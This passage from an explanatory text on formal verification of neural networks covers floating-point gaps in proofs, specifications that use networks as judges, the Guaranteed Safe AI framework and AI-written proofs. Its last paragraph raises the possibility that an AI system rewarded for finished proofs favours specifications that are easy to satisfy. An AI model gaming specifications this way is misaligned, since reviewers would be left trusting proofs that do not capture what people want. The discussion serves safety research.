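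None of these theorems shows that a particular trained transformer is hard to verify. They also don't rule out incomplete verifiers or guarantees that hold for any weights, such as those a grammar mask provides. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, which may be easier to verify. For now, they consider practical verification of transformers largely out of reach.

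### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Even a correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it. SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use as a cheaper substitute for the sigmoid, is x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers it never decreases, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, found this counterexample in 32-bit floating point:

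| Input | 1 + input, after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

The exact value of the second sum is 16.00000286. Just above 16, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so the sum rounds up. This makes the denominator too large, and the output falls. A network with non-negative weights and SoftSign activations can therefore violate monotonicity when it runs, even though the proof that it is monotone takes only one line.

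The order of additions matters too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders, so one set of weights can produce slightly different outputs on different systems. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, a common file format for networks, doesn't contain enough detail to settle such questions.

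One could instead verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdict for each in advance. On average, the verifiers were right in 11% of cases and wrong in 3%, and gave no verdict in the rest. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent hardly helped.

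Proving the property with a wide margin is often more practical, but it still requires a proven bound on how much rounding can change the output for the actual order of operations. Monotonicity often leaves no such margin, because nearly equal inputs may have nearly equal outputs.

### Properties without a formula

All these results assume that the specification is a formula. Suppose an engineer wants a car to brake whenever its camera shows a pedestrian less than 20 metres ahead. The postcondition, a brake command, is easy to write, but nobody has a formula for the precondition, which has to pick out all the possible pixel arrays that show such a pedestrian, including one half hidden behind a van.

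"Harmless" is even harder to specify, because it depends on more than the text. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a medicine, but the same answer could help someone poison a relative, so a condition that checks only the answer cannot be right in both cases.

Researchers who need to measure harmful outputs therefore use other networks as judges. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) studies attacks that make language models produce objectionable text. To choose a judge, Robey compares six automatic classifiers with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses, and reports how often each classifier flags a harmless response or misses a harmful one. Researchers can use a judge with known error rates to measure how often attacks succeed, but not to define harm.

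### Networks inside specifications

One can also put a network into the specification itself. Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed this in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), using the rule that a car must stop at a stop sign. For the pedestrian rule, let D be a separate network that detects nearby pedestrians and f the network that controls the car. The specification becomes

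for all images x, if D(x) reports a pedestrian, then f(x) brakes.

A verifier can treat D and f as one larger network, as it does with two copies of a network in a fairness proof.

D's mistakes become part of the specification. If D fails to detect pedestrians in wheelchairs, the rule doesn't require f to brake for them. If D detects a pedestrian in an image of random noise, the verifier will count that image as a counterexample unless f brakes. To rule out such mistakes, we would have to verify D, which requires the definition of a pedestrian that we lacked. The two networks may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same photographs.

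The proof is still useful because it limits f's failure rate to D's error rate, which can be measured. If D misses 1% of the pedestrians on real roads, f fails to brake for at most 1% of them. That 1% is an estimate from test data, so the guarantee for the car is statistical, although the proof about the two networks is exact. The guarantee also holds only while the roads resemble the test data.

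Networks can also describe changes that are hard to express as a formula, such as snow or fading light. Robey's thesis trains models of natural variation, which take an image and a setting and return a changed version. If G is such a model, z the setting and x₀ a known photograph, the specification is

for all z in a given range, f(G(x₀, z)) is the same class as f(x₀).

This extends local robustness from small pixel changes to realistic ones such as snow. The proof covers the snow that the generator G can generate, but nobody has proved that G can generate all the snow a camera will record. For a related certification method, the thesis bounds S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid with straight lines and refines these bounds where they are too loose.

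### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for AI systems that act in the world. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a limit on a probability, such as the chance of an accident.

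The machine and controller from the section on stable controllers fit this framework. The world model is

next x = 1.5x + u + d,

with a push u and a disturbance d between −0.1 and 0.1. The specification is that the machine must never reach |x| = 2, and a barrier function proves this if it starts with |x| at most 1.8.

The most common objection is that the proof is about the model, not the world. Suppose a steady wind makes d equal to 0.2. From x = 1.8, the state moves to 1.9 and then to 2.05. The machine reaches a forbidden state even though the proof contains no error. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this problem is much worse for the threats that matter most. We have no model of the human body that could prove a new molecule harmless, and we cannot measure the physical world precisely enough to set such a model's starting conditions.

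Proponents reply that a world model can be inexact. It can allow for a range of outcomes, as the term d does, and include uncertainty about which of several theories is right. Engineers already rely on such models for bridges and aircraft. Testing also rests on assumptions about the world, but in a formal model they are written down where others can inspect them. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when they diverge. In the example, a monitor would detect d = 0.2 after one step. But at x = 1.9 even the strongest push cannot hold the machine against that wind, so the monitor helps only if the backup can still act in time.

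Wider ranges make a model more likely to be right but leave fewer provably safe actions. If the model allowed d to be anywhere between −1 and 1, no controller with this motor could keep the machine within any range around the goal. For a system that gives medical or political advice, a cautious model of how people might react could rule out almost every answer.

A second objection is that some properties are hard to specify. Collision limits and power-grid limits are physical quantities, but the "acceptable effects" of a general assistant include effects on people's beliefs and institutions. Proponents therefore tend to start with narrow tasks. They can also avoid some of the hardness results by choosing what to verify. For example, a large AI system could design a small controller with a short proof, so nobody would have to verify the large system.

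In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. The original plan was to use advanced AI to help build world models and proofs, and to combine them into a "gatekeeper" that would check the actions of other AI systems in areas such as energy networks. Published proofs for neural controllers still cover far simpler systems, except where special structure helps.

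### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write proofs that a small program, such as the Lean or Rocq proof checker, verifies step by step. As with the language model that proposes barrier functions, the AI system does not have to be reliable, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

An AI system could do much of the work that people put into the hand-written accuracy proofs. It could try thousands of proof strategies and work through the rounding errors of a particular program, which people find tedious. That would make proofs practical for networks that now seem too laborious to analyse.

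Better proof writers would not overturn the complexity results. Unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, some ReLU networks satisfy their specifications but have no proof of reasonable length for anyone to find. The outlook for trained networks depends on whether such proofs exist, and developers can influence this by training networks to be provable.

An AI system can propose a specification for "harmless" or a world model of a hospital, but a proof checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from these definitions, not that they match what people want. If the system's reward depends on finished proofs, it may favour definitions that are easy to satisfy. For example, "the car brakes whenever its detector reports a pedestrian" is trivially true if the detector never reports one. As proofs become easier to produce, human reviewers will have to spend more time on the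 definitions, and a long formal specification written by an AI system may be as hard to review as the network it describes.
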